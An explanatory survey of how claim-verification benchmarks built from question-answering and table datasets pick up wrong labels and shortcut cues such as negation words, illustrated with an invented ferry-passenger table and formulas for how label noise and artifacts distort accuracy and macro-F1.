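# Wrong labels and shortcut cues in claim-verification benchmarks made from question-answering and table datasets

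## How questions and tables become labelled claims

Claim verification is the task of deciding whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, a declarative sentence that can be true or false. The evidence may be a paragraph, a contract, a table or a whole database. A verifier, now usually a language model, takes the claim and the evidence and returns a label. The label is "entailed" if the evidence supports the claim, and "not entailed" if the evidence contradicts the claim or does not settle it. Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, spell out the convention that a true claim still counts as unsupported when the document does not establish it. For example, a table of French rainfall does not entail that Paris is the capital of France.

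Claim verification matters mostly because language models write things that their sources do not support. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) observe in *MiniCheck* that summarisation, dialogue about a document and retrieval-augmented generation (where a model answers from documents that a search has fetched) all often need this check. A biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 separate facts, so comparing each with five documents takes 130 to 205 judgements. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying the Verifiers* that developers also use verifiers as a training signal to make models more factual.

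Researchers need a benchmark, a fixed set of claims with evidence and labels, to measure how good a verifier is. *DeepFact* (2026), which deals with AI-written research reports, therefore addresses the benchmark before the verifier. Do Rosario and Atef ran GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model of 2026, on 495 human-labelled claims with little or no reasoning before the answer. It reached about 74% balanced accuracy (the average of the shares it got right among supported and among unsupported claims). The model's mistakes account for some of the missing 26 points, and wrong labels may account for others.

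Claim verification is nearly the same problem as the older task of natural language inference, also called recognising textual entailment, which is to decide whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). The usual labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral, and claim verification often merges contradiction and neutral. The standard has always been looser than strict logic. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) quotes early annotation guidelines that count an inference as true if it is "very probable (but not completely certain)". According to Poliak, the first shared entailment challenge, in the 2000s, drew its examples from seven existing tasks, including question answering, so the practice of turning existing questions into claims is at least that old.

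Builders keep doing it for two reasons. Demszky, Guu and Liang (2018), in *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets*, point to supply: question-answering data is abundant, because asking and answering are things people do anyway, and it covers many kinds of reasoning. The other reason is that ordinary verification data is rather easy. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, had a model write out its reasoning for claims from nine datasets and found that most of the work consisted of locating a passage and matching it. Step-by-step checking reached only about 0.9% of cases in the dataset that had the most of it. (They kept only the 24,100 traces, out of 30,400, whose verdict agreed with the human label, which probably threw out many of the harder cases. The imbalance is still very large.)

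Question-answering and table datasets already include information about how difficult each question is. A financial question may come with the calculation behind its answer, and a database question comes with its query. *ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) used the queries to drop simple lookups and keep only questions that require sorting, aggregating, comparing across groups of records or joining at least three tables. *CoverBench* (Jacovi, Ambar and colleagues, 2024) took a similar approach with nine datasets.

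### One question, step by step

Conversion is the whole process that turns a question-answer pair, a table statement or a query result into a labelled claim. An invented example shows where it can go wrong. A ferry company reports its passengers:

| Line | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| North | 41,200 | 46,900 |
| Island | 28,350 | 27,100 |
| Harbour | 12,480 | 15,930 |

A question-answering dataset contains the question "How many passengers did the three lines carry in 2023, to the nearest thousand?" The exact sum is 89,930, so the answer key should list 90,000.

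The builder starts by taking the correct answer from the key without checking it. If the original annotator added up the wrong column and recorded 82,000, the benchmark gains a false claim labelled "entailed". Theologitis and colleagues describe the same problem with an example in which a question about the oldest mayor of Seattle is paired with a query that computes the answer for Portland. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that errors from well-known source datasets reappeared in later benchmarks, sometimes across many generated variants, after builders had assumed the source labels were correct.

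Next the builder needs false claims, since a dataset of this sort supplies only right answers. Producing them is called negative sampling. Multiple-choice questions already include wrong options. For other questions, the builder can instruct a model to write a contradiction, or put the question to several models and keep the answers that differ from the answer key. A model that generates or selects examples is called a seed model. Its score on the finished benchmark is unreliable, because the benchmark may contain its past mistakes.

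Suppose one seed model mistakenly uses the 2022 figure for the Island line, gets 91,180 and answers 91,000. This is a good false answer because it is close to the truth and wrong for a realistic reason. Another model answers 89,930, which is the exact figure, but a mechanical comparison with 90,000 labels it wrong. Names cause the same problem. *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?* (Chen, Choi and Durrett, 2021) mentions a question about a Missouri town to which both "Branson" and "Branson, Missouri" are acceptable answers. If the key contains the mistaken 82,000, a correct answer of 90,000 is also labelled wrong, so one annotator's error produces two wrong labels, with 82,000 marked true and 90,000 marked false.

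Dataset builders then rewrite the question and answer as a statement, by rules, by hand or with a language model. A good rewrite is "The three lines carried 90,000 passengers in 2023, rounded to the nearest thousand." Without the rounding phrase, the claim no longer quite matches the table. Jacovi and colleagues put a rounding example into their rewriting prompt, presumably to prevent this. Older converters made cruder errors. The neural system of Demszky and colleagues turned a question about when Johnson crashed into a wall into "Johnson shot into the wall halfway through the race." Given the question "How old is the vice president of the United States?" and the absurd answer "Mike Pence", the converter of Chen and colleagues returned the statement that Mike Pence is the vice president. That was true at the time, so a wrong answer had become a true claim. Theologitis and colleagues consider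 writing claims from a correct answer easy for gpt-5, which would make wrong answers a more likely source of wrong labels than faulty rewriting.

Builders label a claim "entailed" if it was made from the right answer and "not entailed" if it was made from a wrong one. They can't label claims from wrong answers more specifically using the question-answer pair alone because, as Demszky and colleagues explain, a wrong answer may either contradict the passage or go beyond it. A claim made from the right answer can also be mislabelled if the evidence doesn't support it. Chen and colleagues cite a question about who developed the central processing unit. The listed answer is John von Neumann, but the sentence offered as evidence never mentions a processor. In the ferry case, this would happen if the Harbour figures were in a footnote and the builder copied only the table.

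The label now depends on where the answer came from, so any trace of that origin in the wording reveals the label. For example, the answer key might always use bare numbers, while the seed models often write "approximately 91,000" and the rewriter keeps "approximately". Across thousands of claims, that word would then appear only in those labelled "not entailed", and a verifier could correctly label the claims containing it without looking at the tables.

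Finally, the builder selects which examples to keep, usually the harder ones. Keeping the examples that strong models get wrong collects mislabelled claims along with hard ones. For example, a model that adds the column correctly will reject the claim of 82,000 passengers, and its answer will count as an error against the mistaken label. Jacovi and colleagues point out this danger and offer claim-only sampling as an alternative, which keeps the examples that models get wrong when they see the claim without its evidence.

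### Names for the faults

Label noise means that some examples are recorded with the wrong label. The 82,000 claim is one of these, and anyone who adds up the column can correct its label. An example is ambiguous if careful readers can defend more than one label for it. "The three lines carried 90,000 passengers in 2023", with no mention of rounding, is ambiguous because one reader may accept it as ordinary speech while another rejects it because the table gives 89,930. Seo and colleagues have a category for this kind of ambiguity, with an example in which the document gives 1000.3 and the statement gives 1000.

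*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) defines an annotation error as a label given for an invalid reason, while genuine variation has valid reasons on each side. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) lists sloppiness, misunderstood instructions and technical trouble among the invalid reasons. A benchmark can settle some of its ambiguous examples by stating a rule on rounding. Without such a rule, these examples do more harm in a test than in training data. A test treats every label as the truth, whereas in training data, as *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* argues, noise averages out over many examples.

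An artifact is a feature, created by the way a dataset was made, that predicts the label without the reasoning being tested. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, gave the name to patterns that crowd workers left when they wrote hypotheses on request. They stress that an artifact doesn't make any individual example incorrect. In the ferry claims, for example, "approximately 91,000" really is false. The problem is how "approximately" is distributed across the whole set, so someone who checks claims one at a time can approve them all and miss it.

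When an artifact makes the converted dataset easier than its source, the result is difficulty loss. The original ferry question demands the right column and a sum of three numbers. The claim with "approximately" in it demands that a verifier notice one word. (Going from an open question to a choice between two labels also makes lucky guesses likelier, but that comes with the format and chance-level scores allow for it.)

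The usual test for artifacts is the claim-only baseline, the score of a model that is given the claim but not the evidence. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) uses such an experiment to test whether the way false scientific claims are written leaves cues to their labels. A score clearly above chance can come from artifacts, but it can also come from facts the model learned in training, such as the capital of France. A model can't have learned facts about an invented ferry company this way, but many of the real tables come from Wikipedia, so their contents may have been in the training data.

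### What the faults do to a score

Accuracy is the share of claims on which the verifier's label matches the recorded one. Chance level is the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 50% for a coin toss between two labels. Accuracy misleads when one label is more common. If 60 of 100 claims are entailed, a verifier that always answers "entailed" has 60% accuracy, the same as one that correctly labels 36 of the 60 entailed claims and 24 of the other 40.

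| | Accuracy | F1, entailed | F1, not entailed | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier A | 60% | 75.0 | 0.0 | 37.5 |
| Verifier B | 60% | 64.3 | 54.5 | 59.4 |

A label's F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of the verifier's uses of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of the claims with that label that it finds. Verifier B labels 52 claims "entailed" and is right about 36 of them, so its precision is 69.2%, its recall is 60% and its F1 is 64.3. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over the labels, so each label counts equally however rare it is. Seo and colleagues chose it because labels in these benchmarks are often imbalanced. With two labels, guessing by coin toss scores roughly 50, and a score well below that usually means that a verifier gives most claims the same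 label.

Balanced accuracy is an average, so it can hide differences in how often verifiers mark unsupported claims as supported. Do Rosario and Atef compared GPT-6 Astra with a much cheaper verifier and found that their balanced accuracy differed by 0.56 points. However, the cheaper verifier marked 23.2% of the unsupported claims as supported, compared with 14.1% for GPT-6 Astra.

Wrong labels pull scores down at the top. Let *a* be the share of claims that a verifier truly judges correctly and *n* the share of wrong labels, and assume that the two kinds of mistake are independent. The verifier earns a point when it is right about a correctly labelled claim, and also when it is wrong about a mislabelled one, so

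measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *n*) + (1 − *a*)*n*.

With 5% of the labels wrong, a perfect verifier scores 95%, a verifier that is right 90% of the time scores 86%, and random guessing scores 50%. If *n* is the fraction of labels that are wrong, the gap between two verifiers' scores is multiplied by 1 − 2*n*, so with 5% wrong a ten-point gap becomes nine points.

Artifacts raise the score a program can get without reading the tables. If "approximately" appears in 20 of 50 not-entailed claims and in none of 50 entailed claims, a program that answers "not entailed" whenever it finds the word, and "entailed" otherwise, gets 20 + 50 = 70 of the 100 claims right. This shortcut can also work on some mislabelled claims. If a seed model wrote "approximately 90,000" and a mistaken answer key marked that as wrong, the word still predicts the recorded label, while a verifier that did the sum correctly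 is scored as wrong.

The two effects can also hide each other. Suppose a verifier would judge 80% of claims correctly from the table alone, but has also learned the cue and so gets all 20 "approximately" claims right. It scores 84%. Now let 4 of the other 80 claims carry wrong labels. By the formula above, it gets 77% of those 80, or 61.6 points, and its total falls to 81.6%. That is less than two points from its true ability, even though a program that ignores the evidence scores 70% on this benchmark and a perfect verifier cannot score above 96%.

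## What human checks find in converted claims

People have to read the claims in a converted dataset to find the share of wrong labels, because they can't work it out from the dataset's design. Several groups have done this since 2018, mostly on samples of between a hundred and two thousand claims. They checked whether each rewritten sentence still means what the question and answer meant together, and whether its label is right. Rewriting errors are uncommon for short questions and frequent for long ones. Wrong labels depend more on where the builder got the false answers than on question length.

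### Rewriting by rules and by a neural network

Demszky and colleagues built two rewriting systems. The rule-based one starts with a parser, a program that marks each word's part of speech and works out which words depend on which. The system then picks out the question word, the main verb, any auxiliary such as "does" and any loose prepositions, undoes the question's word order and adds the answer. To convert "Where does Jim go to buy groceries?" with the answer "Trader Joe's", it has to drop "does", change "go" to "goes", recognise that "where" belongs to "go" and not to "buy", and choose a preposition, because the answer doesn't include one. Small words like these are the hard part, since it is difficult to write a rule that produces "at WHO" but "at *the* UN". Parsing errors caused only about 10% of the system's mistakes.

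For the second system, the researchers collected about 100,000 rewrites from crowd workers and trained a neural network on them. The network reads the question and answer and writes the statement word by word, copying words from the input where that helps. Some workers wrote statements from scratch, while others corrected the output of the rules. None of them saw the passage, so they couldn't add facts from it. In a comparison of 100 statements of each kind, 91% of those written from scratch were grammatical and complete, against 97% of the corrected ones. Human rewrites therefore contain errors too, and the test data consisted entirely of statements written from scratch.

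The main test was how often a system's output matched a human rewrite word for word, ignoring capitals and punctuation:

| Source of the questions | Rules | Neural network | Best of the network's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieQA (film plots) | 38% | 44% | 52% |
| NewsQA (news articles) | 49% | 49% | 58% |
| QAMR (single sentences) | 54% | 57% | 67% |
| RACE (English exams) | 30% | 44% | 55% |
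| SQuAD (Wikipedia) | 45% | 53% | 62% |

A correct statement can differ from its reference, so the network's match rate of 44 to 57% doesn't mean that half of its statements were wrong. "Marathon Oil is an example of a corporate sponsor" and "An example of a corporate sponsor is Marathon Oil" are equally good, but at most one of them matches a given reference. Crowd workers also rated 100 examples from each dataset on five-point scales. For grammar, the network averaged 3.9, the rules 3.8 and human rewrites 4.6, where 4 means good but slightly unnatural. For completeness, both systems came within 0.3 points of the human average of 4.8, where 4 means that the missing words don't affect the meaning. The typical statement was therefore clumsy but kept its content. However, these averages don't show how often the rare bad statements that damage a benchmark occur.

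Some of the rules' errors were harmless, such as "Madonna was born in August 16, 1958". The rules did worse when the answer was a clause. One output begins "Tyler asks the Narrator to hit him asks who to hit them", and another is "The guys learn that he has never killed anyone about Jones." The network's errors could be harder to spot. A question about where someone is overlooked, with the answer "American society", became "Someone overlooked is in American society." The meaning has changed but the sentence is grammatical, so a grammar filter would miss it. The network did better than the rules on short inputs, but the rules did better on inputs longer than about 30 words.

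Zhang, Radev and colleagues (2020) used the rule-based system in *DART* to turn questions about Wikipedia tables into statements. They skipped every question whose query counted, summed, averaged or sorted anything, removed bad sentences by hand, and kept 4,204. Annotators then rated 100 of these and found 56% fully faithful to the table data and 88% at least mostly faithful, compared with 81% and 99% for sentences that people had written about other tables. The rule-based system may not have caused all the errors in the remaining 12%, because a separate program chose which table cells to pair with each sentence and may have chosen the wrong ones.

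### The MovieQA label check

Even a perfectly written claim can have the wrong label if the rule for assigning labels based on answers fails. Demszky and colleagues tested that rule on 2,000 claims made from 1,000 questions in MovieQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about film plots. For each question, they made one claim with the right answer and one with a randomly chosen wrong option. The right-answer claims came from the human-written test set, so bad machine rewriting can't explain the results for those claims.

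Crowd workers read each claim with its passage and rated how likely the claim was to be true. They rated more than 90% of the right-answer claims as more likely true than false, and about 80% of the wrong-answer claims as not likely to be true. Readers therefore found roughly one in five wrong-answer claims likely to be true, although a builder would label these claims "not entailed". Such mismatches between label and rating were less than half as common among right-answer claims.

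Across both halves, a little under 15% of the ratings contradict the label. If all of those labels were wrong, a perfect verifier would score only about 85% on such a benchmark. The true share of wrong labels could be lower, because crowd workers make mistakes and some may have relied on having seen the film. It could also be higher, because "more likely true than false" is a weaker standard than "the passage supports it", and a stricter reader would probably have rejected more of the right-answer claims. About half of the examples in each group didn't fit cleanly into either entailment or contradiction, so much of that 15% is likely to be ambiguous claims rather than errors.

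A wrong option in a multiple-choice question can become a plausible claim because test-takers choose the best of several answers, while a converted claim is judged without the alternatives. Suppose a ferry captain in a passage turns back in rising wind with little fuel left. The question is why the captain turned back, the correct answer is "low fuel", and one of the wrong options is "bad weather". Bad weather is the weaker answer, but many readers would accept "The captain turned back because of bad weather" as a claim on its own.

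A claim made from a wrong answer can contradict the passage or simply lack support in it, which is why converters use only two labels. If the passage reports that the captain phoned the harbour office, "The captain phoned his brother" is a wrong answer to the question of whom he phoned, but the passage doesn't rule it out, because he may have made two calls. A question that the passage can't answer doesn't always give a neutral claim either. In an example from Demszky and colleagues, the only information in the passage is that the score was negative, so the question "What was the exact score?" has no answer, but the passage contradicts the claim made from the proposed answer "10".

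### Missing answers and lost referents

Larger language models fixed many of the awkward sentences. Chen and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter version of T5, a general text model, on the same human rewrites. It could handle oddly structured questions such as "the first vice president of India who became the president later was?" The rules replaced "who" with the answer, while T5 correctly put the answer at the end. It still failed on long questions. Given one that opens with a full sentence about Theodore Roosevelt founding the Progressive Party and then asks for the party's other name, T5 returned only the opening sentence.

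A claim that leaves out the answer is worse than an ungrammatical one. The Roosevelt sentence is true whatever answer the builder meant to test, so if that answer was wrong, the benchmark contains a true claim labelled "not entailed". The same fault in a four-option question would produce four identical true claims, three of them wrongly labelled.

Fortier-Dubois and Rosati (2022), in *Using contradictions improves question answering systems*, found that a small T5 could leave the answer out of the statement it wrote, and that larger versions were hardly better. They first tried constrained decoding, which forces the model to include the answer in its output, but this often produced ungrammatical or nonsensical sentences. Instead, they added the answer to the end of any statement that contained less than 50% of the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words). The threshold is that low because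 a good rewrite may rephrase the answer or change its pronouns.

This guarantees that a statement contains most of the answer's words, but not that they are in the right place. "Someone overlooked is in American society" contains the whole answer and would pass. So would a statement that kept "office" from "the harbour office" but lost "harbour". When the repair does apply, it leaves a loose phrase at the end of the sentence, and the verifier has to infer how the two are related. Fortier-Dubois and Rosati accepted that the repair would make some statements redundant, which was reasonable for ranking candidate answers, but in a benchmark each of these statements is a test item.

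A converted claim can also contain the right answer but fail to identify its subject, because a phrase like "the work" or "this region" may be unclear outside its original document. The same thing happens to evidence. Chen and colleagues gave their verifier only the sentence containing the answer, after a model had rewritten it to stand alone by filling in full names and replacing pronouns, a step called decontextualisation. For a question about who wrote *The Art of War*, the sentence began "The work, which is attributed to", and the model left "The work" unchanged. The original passage supports the claim that Sun Tzu wrote the book, but the shortened evidence doesn't, so "entailed" is no longer the right label.

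Sometimes the missing information comes later in the passage, in text that this kind of rewriting never uses. For example, the sentence that introduces the band Roxette doesn't mention "It Must Have Been Love", which appears later in a list of hits. Chen and colleagues found that an off-the-shelf verifier did better with the full passage than with the rewritten sentence on two of their five datasets, but worse on others.

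Benchmark builders now try to catch claims that refer to something the reader can't see. Theologitis and colleagues have model judges check whether each claim is self-contained, to remove phrases like "the question above". *Encyclo-K* (2025), a benchmark made from statements in books, forbids "our country", "this region" and references to numbered formulas.

Chen and colleagues read 300 cases in which their verifier disagreed with the recorded label, 100 from each of three datasets. They blamed question conversion for 7 and decontextualisation for 11, together 6% of the cases. This is a share of the verifier's apparent errors, not an error rate for conversion, because they didn't read garbled claims to which the verifier happened to give the recorded label. The evidence was a bigger source of trouble than the rewriting. In 67 of the 300 cases, the answer was right but the sentence offered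 as evidence didn't support it.

### Error rates for rewriting in 2025 and 2026

Language models now do most of the rewriting, and builders tend to assume that they do it well. There are few actual counts. The largest comes from Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, who had Claude Sonnet 4.6 generate 11,000 questions with answers and matching statements, and trained a small rewriting model, mT5, on them. Annotators read 1,353 statements:

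| Verdict | Share |
|---|---|
| Correct | 90.0% |
| Grammar error, meaning intact | 1.2% |
| Changed meaning | 1.3% |
| Failed as a rewrite | 7.5% |

Most of the failures were a question and its answer stuck together, which are easy to see and filter. Fewer statements had a changed meaning, but these are more dangerous because they look normal.

The error rate depended heavily on the kind of question. When the question followed one or more sentences of context, 32.9% of the statements failed and another 9.6% changed the meaning. For unfinished sentences and fill-in-the-blank items, the combined error rate was below 1%. The Roosevelt example showed the same problem five years earlier. It is not quite clear which model made the errors. Yotkova and colleagues describe the sample as part of the dataset that Claude wrote, but they attribute the errors to the small mT5 and suggest replacing it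 with a larger model. Only one person judged each statement. The results suggest that conversion is less reliable for long questions, but they should not be taken as a measure of what the best models can do.

The work of Theologitis and colleagues, who made claims from database questions, is a better guide to strong models. Doctoral-level annotators checked 150 claims and found problems in 4, or 2.7%. With a sample that small, the true rate could be from about 1% to 7%. The observed rate is still well below the 10% in the other study, and it covers labels as well as wording.

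*Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) uses a less thorough check. It has gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model, turn all the options of a multiple-choice question into statements at once. A program then drops the question if the number of statements differs from the number of options. Few questions failed this test except in MMLU-Pro, a hard exam set with more than nine options per question on average. The test detects a missing statement but not one that leaves out a condition from the question.

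Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *ART*, test a verification method on claims that earlier researchers made from medical exam questions and from yes/no questions, with labels taken directly from the recorded answers. They describe each set as 250 true and 250 false claims. For one small model, two versions of their method differ by 1.9 percentage points on the medical set, or about ten claims. With an error rate like the one in the database claims, about 13 of the 500 claims would be bad, which is more than that difference.

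*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how models react to false statements, mostly avoids rewriting. It uses only exam items that were unfinished sentences or had a blank, such as "Sunspots increase every ___ years", and inserts each of the four options. This gives one true and three false statements for each of 1,756 items, in five languages. The study also filters for statements that make sense on their own. Yotkova and colleagues found an error rate below 1% for these formats, so this looks like the safest way to convert a question. But it only works for questions that already have the right form, and questions that need a calculation over a table seldom do.

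### Where the false claims come from

If a supposedly wrong answer is actually right, the claim made from it will be wrongly labeled false, however well it is rewritten. Builders have five common sources of false claims, and each can accidentally produce a true claim. The examples below use the invented ferry company, whose North and Harbour lines gained passengers between 2022 and 2023 while its Island line lost some.

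| Source | How a true claim ends up labelled "not entailed" |
|---|---|
| Wrong options from a multiple-choice question | The question is which line grew fastest, and the answer is Harbour. The rewriter drops "fastest", and the option "North" becomes "The North line grew." |
| Model answers that differ from the key | The question asks for a line that grew. The key has North and the model answers Harbour. |
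| Answers swapped between similar questions | The busiest line of 2022 goes into a claim about 2023, but North was the busiest in both years. |
| Inverted yes/no answers | "Did passenger numbers fall?" has the answer "yes" because the annotator was thinking of the Island line. "Passenger numbers did not fall" is true of the whole company. |
| Edited true claims | "The Island line carried 27,100 passengers in 2023" becomes "more than 27,000". |

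The second source is the riskiest on the evidence so far, because an answer that differs from the key may still be correct. Chen and colleagues labelled their training pairs by comparing model answers with the key. In 80 of the 300 cases they read, the verifier had accepted an answer that the key counted as wrong. In 23 of those, the answer overlapped with the recorded one and was acceptable, like "Branson" for "Branson, Missouri". In another 26, the key was wrong or lacked an acceptable answer. Together, these two groups make up 49 of the 80 cases, including 24 of the 26 from the trivia dataset TriviaQA. The 80 cases are a biased sample, since a verifier that works at all will tend to accept the "wrong" answers that are actually right.

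Yotkova and colleagues provide figures without that bias. They took about 1,000 questions from school and university tests, removed the answer options, and had three models answer them. Annotators then sorted the answers into classes, including one for correct answers that differ from the recorded answer. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, gave 235 of these and 135 wrong answers, counting those that added something false to a correct answer. A benchmark builder who collected both groups as false answers would have 370, of which 64% would be correct. By the same calculation, the share is 68% for the small open model Qwen3 and 32% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

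Incomplete answers are another source of wrong labels. If the answer key lists three cities and the model names only two of them, the answer is incomplete, but a claim that mentions just those two is usually true. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave 251 incomplete answers.

These numbers don't apply to every converted benchmark, for two reasons. First, the test questions were written to be asked with answer options, and many become open-ended without them, whereas a question about the total number of ferry passengers has only one answer, apart from rounding and format. Second, a correct answer is mislabelled only if the evidence also supports it. This is more likely when the evidence is a full table or database, which probably contains the other correct answers too.

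Using better models doesn't make it safer to take false claims from model answers that disagree with the answer key. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 answers in a key are wrong, and that models answer those 30 questions correctly. A weak model that makes 200 mistakes on the other questions disagrees with the key 230 times, and 13% of its supposedly false answers are correct. A strong model that makes 20 mistakes disagrees 50 times, and 60% of its supposedly false answers are correct. Any builder who uses a 2026 model this way needs another method to confirm that its answers are wrong. CoverBench, which takes some of its false claims from model answers, has answer-matching checks for this.

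Question writers meant the wrong options to be false, which reduces labeling errors, but the MovieQA check still found about one in five likely to be true. The rate should be lower for questions with a single correct number and higher for those that ask for a main reason or a most likely diagnosis. Swapping answers between questions carries a similar risk if the questions are close in meaning, as in the FaVIQ dataset, which swaps answers between two readings of the same ambiguous question.

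Yes/no questions are easier to convert into correctly labeled claims because there is no third answer that could also be correct. The answer to "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" is "no", so "Aristotle used a laptop" is false, and nobody has to invent a wrong answer to create a false claim. The label is correct as long as the recorded answer is. However, evidence often falls somewhere between yes and no, especially in medicine.

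*Med-V1* (2026) introduces two small models that check biomedical claims and tests them on five datasets, two of which come from yes/no questions. Two annotators reviewed 20 apparent errors per dataset for each model. In the claims made from BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, they found the model's verdict acceptable in 17 of 20 cases for one model and 16 of 20 for the other. In those made from PubMedQA, the counts were 7 and 13. Across these two datasets, the annotators accepted 53 of 80 verdicts (66%), compared with 74 of 120 (62%) across the three datasets that didn't come from yes/no questions.

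The difference is too small to attribute to conversion, although the paper lists the rewording of yes/no questions among the causes of disputed cases. Biomedical claims seem hard to label however they are made. "Acceptable" is also a lenient standard, because the annotators could see the model's output and the models answer on a five-point scale that includes partial agreement. One claim said that four treatments help with post-traumatic stress, but the source covered only two of them. The recorded label was neutral and the model chose partial agreement. Both answers can be defended, so cases like this don't show that the recorded label was wrong.

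Editing a true claim gives the builder the most control. In *Encyclo-K*, the model DeepSeek-R1 turns correct statements from books into false ones, for example by substituting a concept, reversing cause and effect or moving an event in time. It must also explain why each new statement is wrong, which gives a reviewer something definite to check. The label can still be wrong if the edit is too weak to make the claim false, as with "more than 27,000", or if the original claim was not true. For example, if the answer key mistakenly gives the ferry total as 82,000 and an editor changes it to 90,000, the correct figure, the new claim is true but labelled false.

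No study has compared all five sources on the same questions, so any ranking is tentative. For open-ended questions, model answers seem to carry the highest risk of wrong labels, followed by wrong options. Inverted and edited claims are probably the safest if the originals are sound, but these safer methods change the wording in more regular ways. Inverting a "yes" usually requires adding "not", whereas Demszky and colleagues found no excess of negation words in the claims made from MovieQA's wrong options.

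## How negation and other wording come to predict the label

Inverting a recorded yes/no answer usually gives a correctly labelled false claim, but it also determines which claims contain the word "not". The question "Does the drug reduce pain?" has four possible outcomes:

| Recorded answer | Builder keeps it | Builder inverts it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | "The drug reduces pain" (true) | "The drug does not reduce pain" (false) |
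| No | "The drug does not reduce pain" (true) | "The drug reduces pain" (false) |

Negation is associated with false claims in the first row and true claims in the second. These associations cancel out if the source has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. If most answers are "yes", most claims containing "not" will be false, and a verifier can use the word as a shortcut.

A program that answers "false" when it finds a negation, and "true" otherwise, labels both claims in the first row correctly and both in the second incorrectly. Its accuracy therefore equals the share of "yes" answers in the source, however many answers the builder inverts. If 30% of the answers are "yes", the program scores 30%, and the opposite rule scores 70%.

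Of the 1,000 questions that experts labelled in *PubMedQA*, a widely used set of biomedical questions (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019), 55.2% have the answer "yes", 33.8% "no" and 11.0% "maybe". Without the "maybe" questions, 62% of the answers are "yes", so the program would get that share of the claims right without reading an abstract. If the builder keeps the "maybe" questions and labels their claims "not entailed" whether or not they contain a negation, the program would get about 61% right.

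PubMedQA also has 211,300 artificial questions, 92.8% of which have the answer "yes". A script made them from article titles that were statements, such as "Spontaneous electrocardiogram alterations predict ventricular fibrillation in Brugada syndrome". It turned each title into a question and based the answer only on whether the title's verb was negated, recording "no" if it was and "yes" if it wasn't. The shortcut would score 92.8% on claims made from these questions. Jin and colleagues intended the questions for training, not testing.

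Jacovi and colleagues found this cue when they converted PubMedQA for CoverBench. Claims with a negation were more often "not entailed", until a later selection step neutralised the pattern. Inverting a claim with an opposite instead of "not" can avoid the cue, but it can also introduce wrong labels. For example, if the recorded answer to "Does the drug reduce pain?" is "no", the claim "The drug increases pain" would be labelled true, but it may be false because the drug may have no effect on pain.

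Claims can also be made from yes/no questions without inverting anything. *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (Thorne, Glockner and colleagues, 2021) does this with BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions that people had typed into a search engine. Crowd workers turned each question into a statement, keeping as many of its words as they could, and other workers judged the statement against Wikipedia. "Is sweet Italian sausage the same as mild?" became "Sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild", although the evidence describes a difference (sweet basil). A question with the answer "no" therefore gives a false claim with no added "not". The surplus of "yes" answers remains, and 68.6% of the claims with a definite verdict are supported. This imbalance is easier to notice than one attached to a single word, because it shows up in the label counts, and macro-F1 allows for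 it.

### Two measures of a cue

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(*w*, *c*) = log [P(*w*, *c*) / (P(*w*) · P(*c*))]

Here P(*w*, *c*) is the share of claims that contain the word *w* and have the label *c*, while P(*w*) and P(*c*) are the shares with the word and with the label. PMI is zero if the two are unrelated and positive if the word is more common under that label. Local mutual information (LMI) multiplies this by the share of claims in which word and label occur together:

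LMI(*w*, *c*) = P(*w*, *c*) · log [P(*w*, *c*) / (P(*w*) · P(*c*))]

Suppose a builder takes 80 questions with the answer "yes" and 20 with the answer "no", and inverts half of each group. The result is 100 claims, half of them false:

| | False | True |
|---|---|---|
| With negation | 40 | 10 |
| Without negation | 10 | 40 |

The rule "negation means false" correctly labels 80 of the 100 claims: 40 that are negated and false, and 40 that are neither. Negation and falsehood occur together in 0.4 of the claims, and each occurs in 0.5, so the PMI is ln(0.4 / 0.25) = ln 1.6, or about 0.47. The LMI is 0.4 × 0.47, or about 0.19.

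Now suppose that "approximately" appears in two of the false claims and in none of the true ones. Its PMI is ln 2, about 0.69, which is higher than negation's. But a rule based on it gets only 52 of the 100 claims right, because the word appears in only two of them. Its LMI is about 0.014, so LMI ranks it below negation, which is the more useful order. Gururangan and colleagues used PMI but added 100 to every count first, which keeps rare words from ranking highest.

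LMI values from different studies are hard to compare because some researchers count phrases instead of claims. If each of the 100 claims contained ten two-word phrases, and one of those phrases carried the negation, counting phrases would lower the LMI from 0.19 to 0.019, even though the rule would still score 80%.

### Giveaway words in claims that people wrote

The first systematic counts of words that predict the label came from natural language inference data, in which crowd workers had written the hypotheses. For SNLI, a large dataset of this kind, workers read an image caption and wrote one sentence that it entailed, one that it contradicted and one that it left open. Gururangan and colleagues found that the five words most typical of contradictions were "nobody", "sleeping", "no", "tv" and "cat". Workers could contradict nearly any caption about an activity by writing that the person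 was sleeping, and many of the photographs showed dogs, which they could replace with a cat. In the more varied MultiNLI, the top five were "never", "no", "nothing", "any" and "none", and "no" alone appeared in 7.6% of the contradictions.

The other labels also had typical wording. Entailed sentences used general words such as "animal" and "outdoors", while neutral ones added details or purposes that the caption didn't mention. The instructions may have encouraged this, because their sample answers were "There are animals outdoors" for entailment and a sentence ending in "to catch a stick" for neutral.

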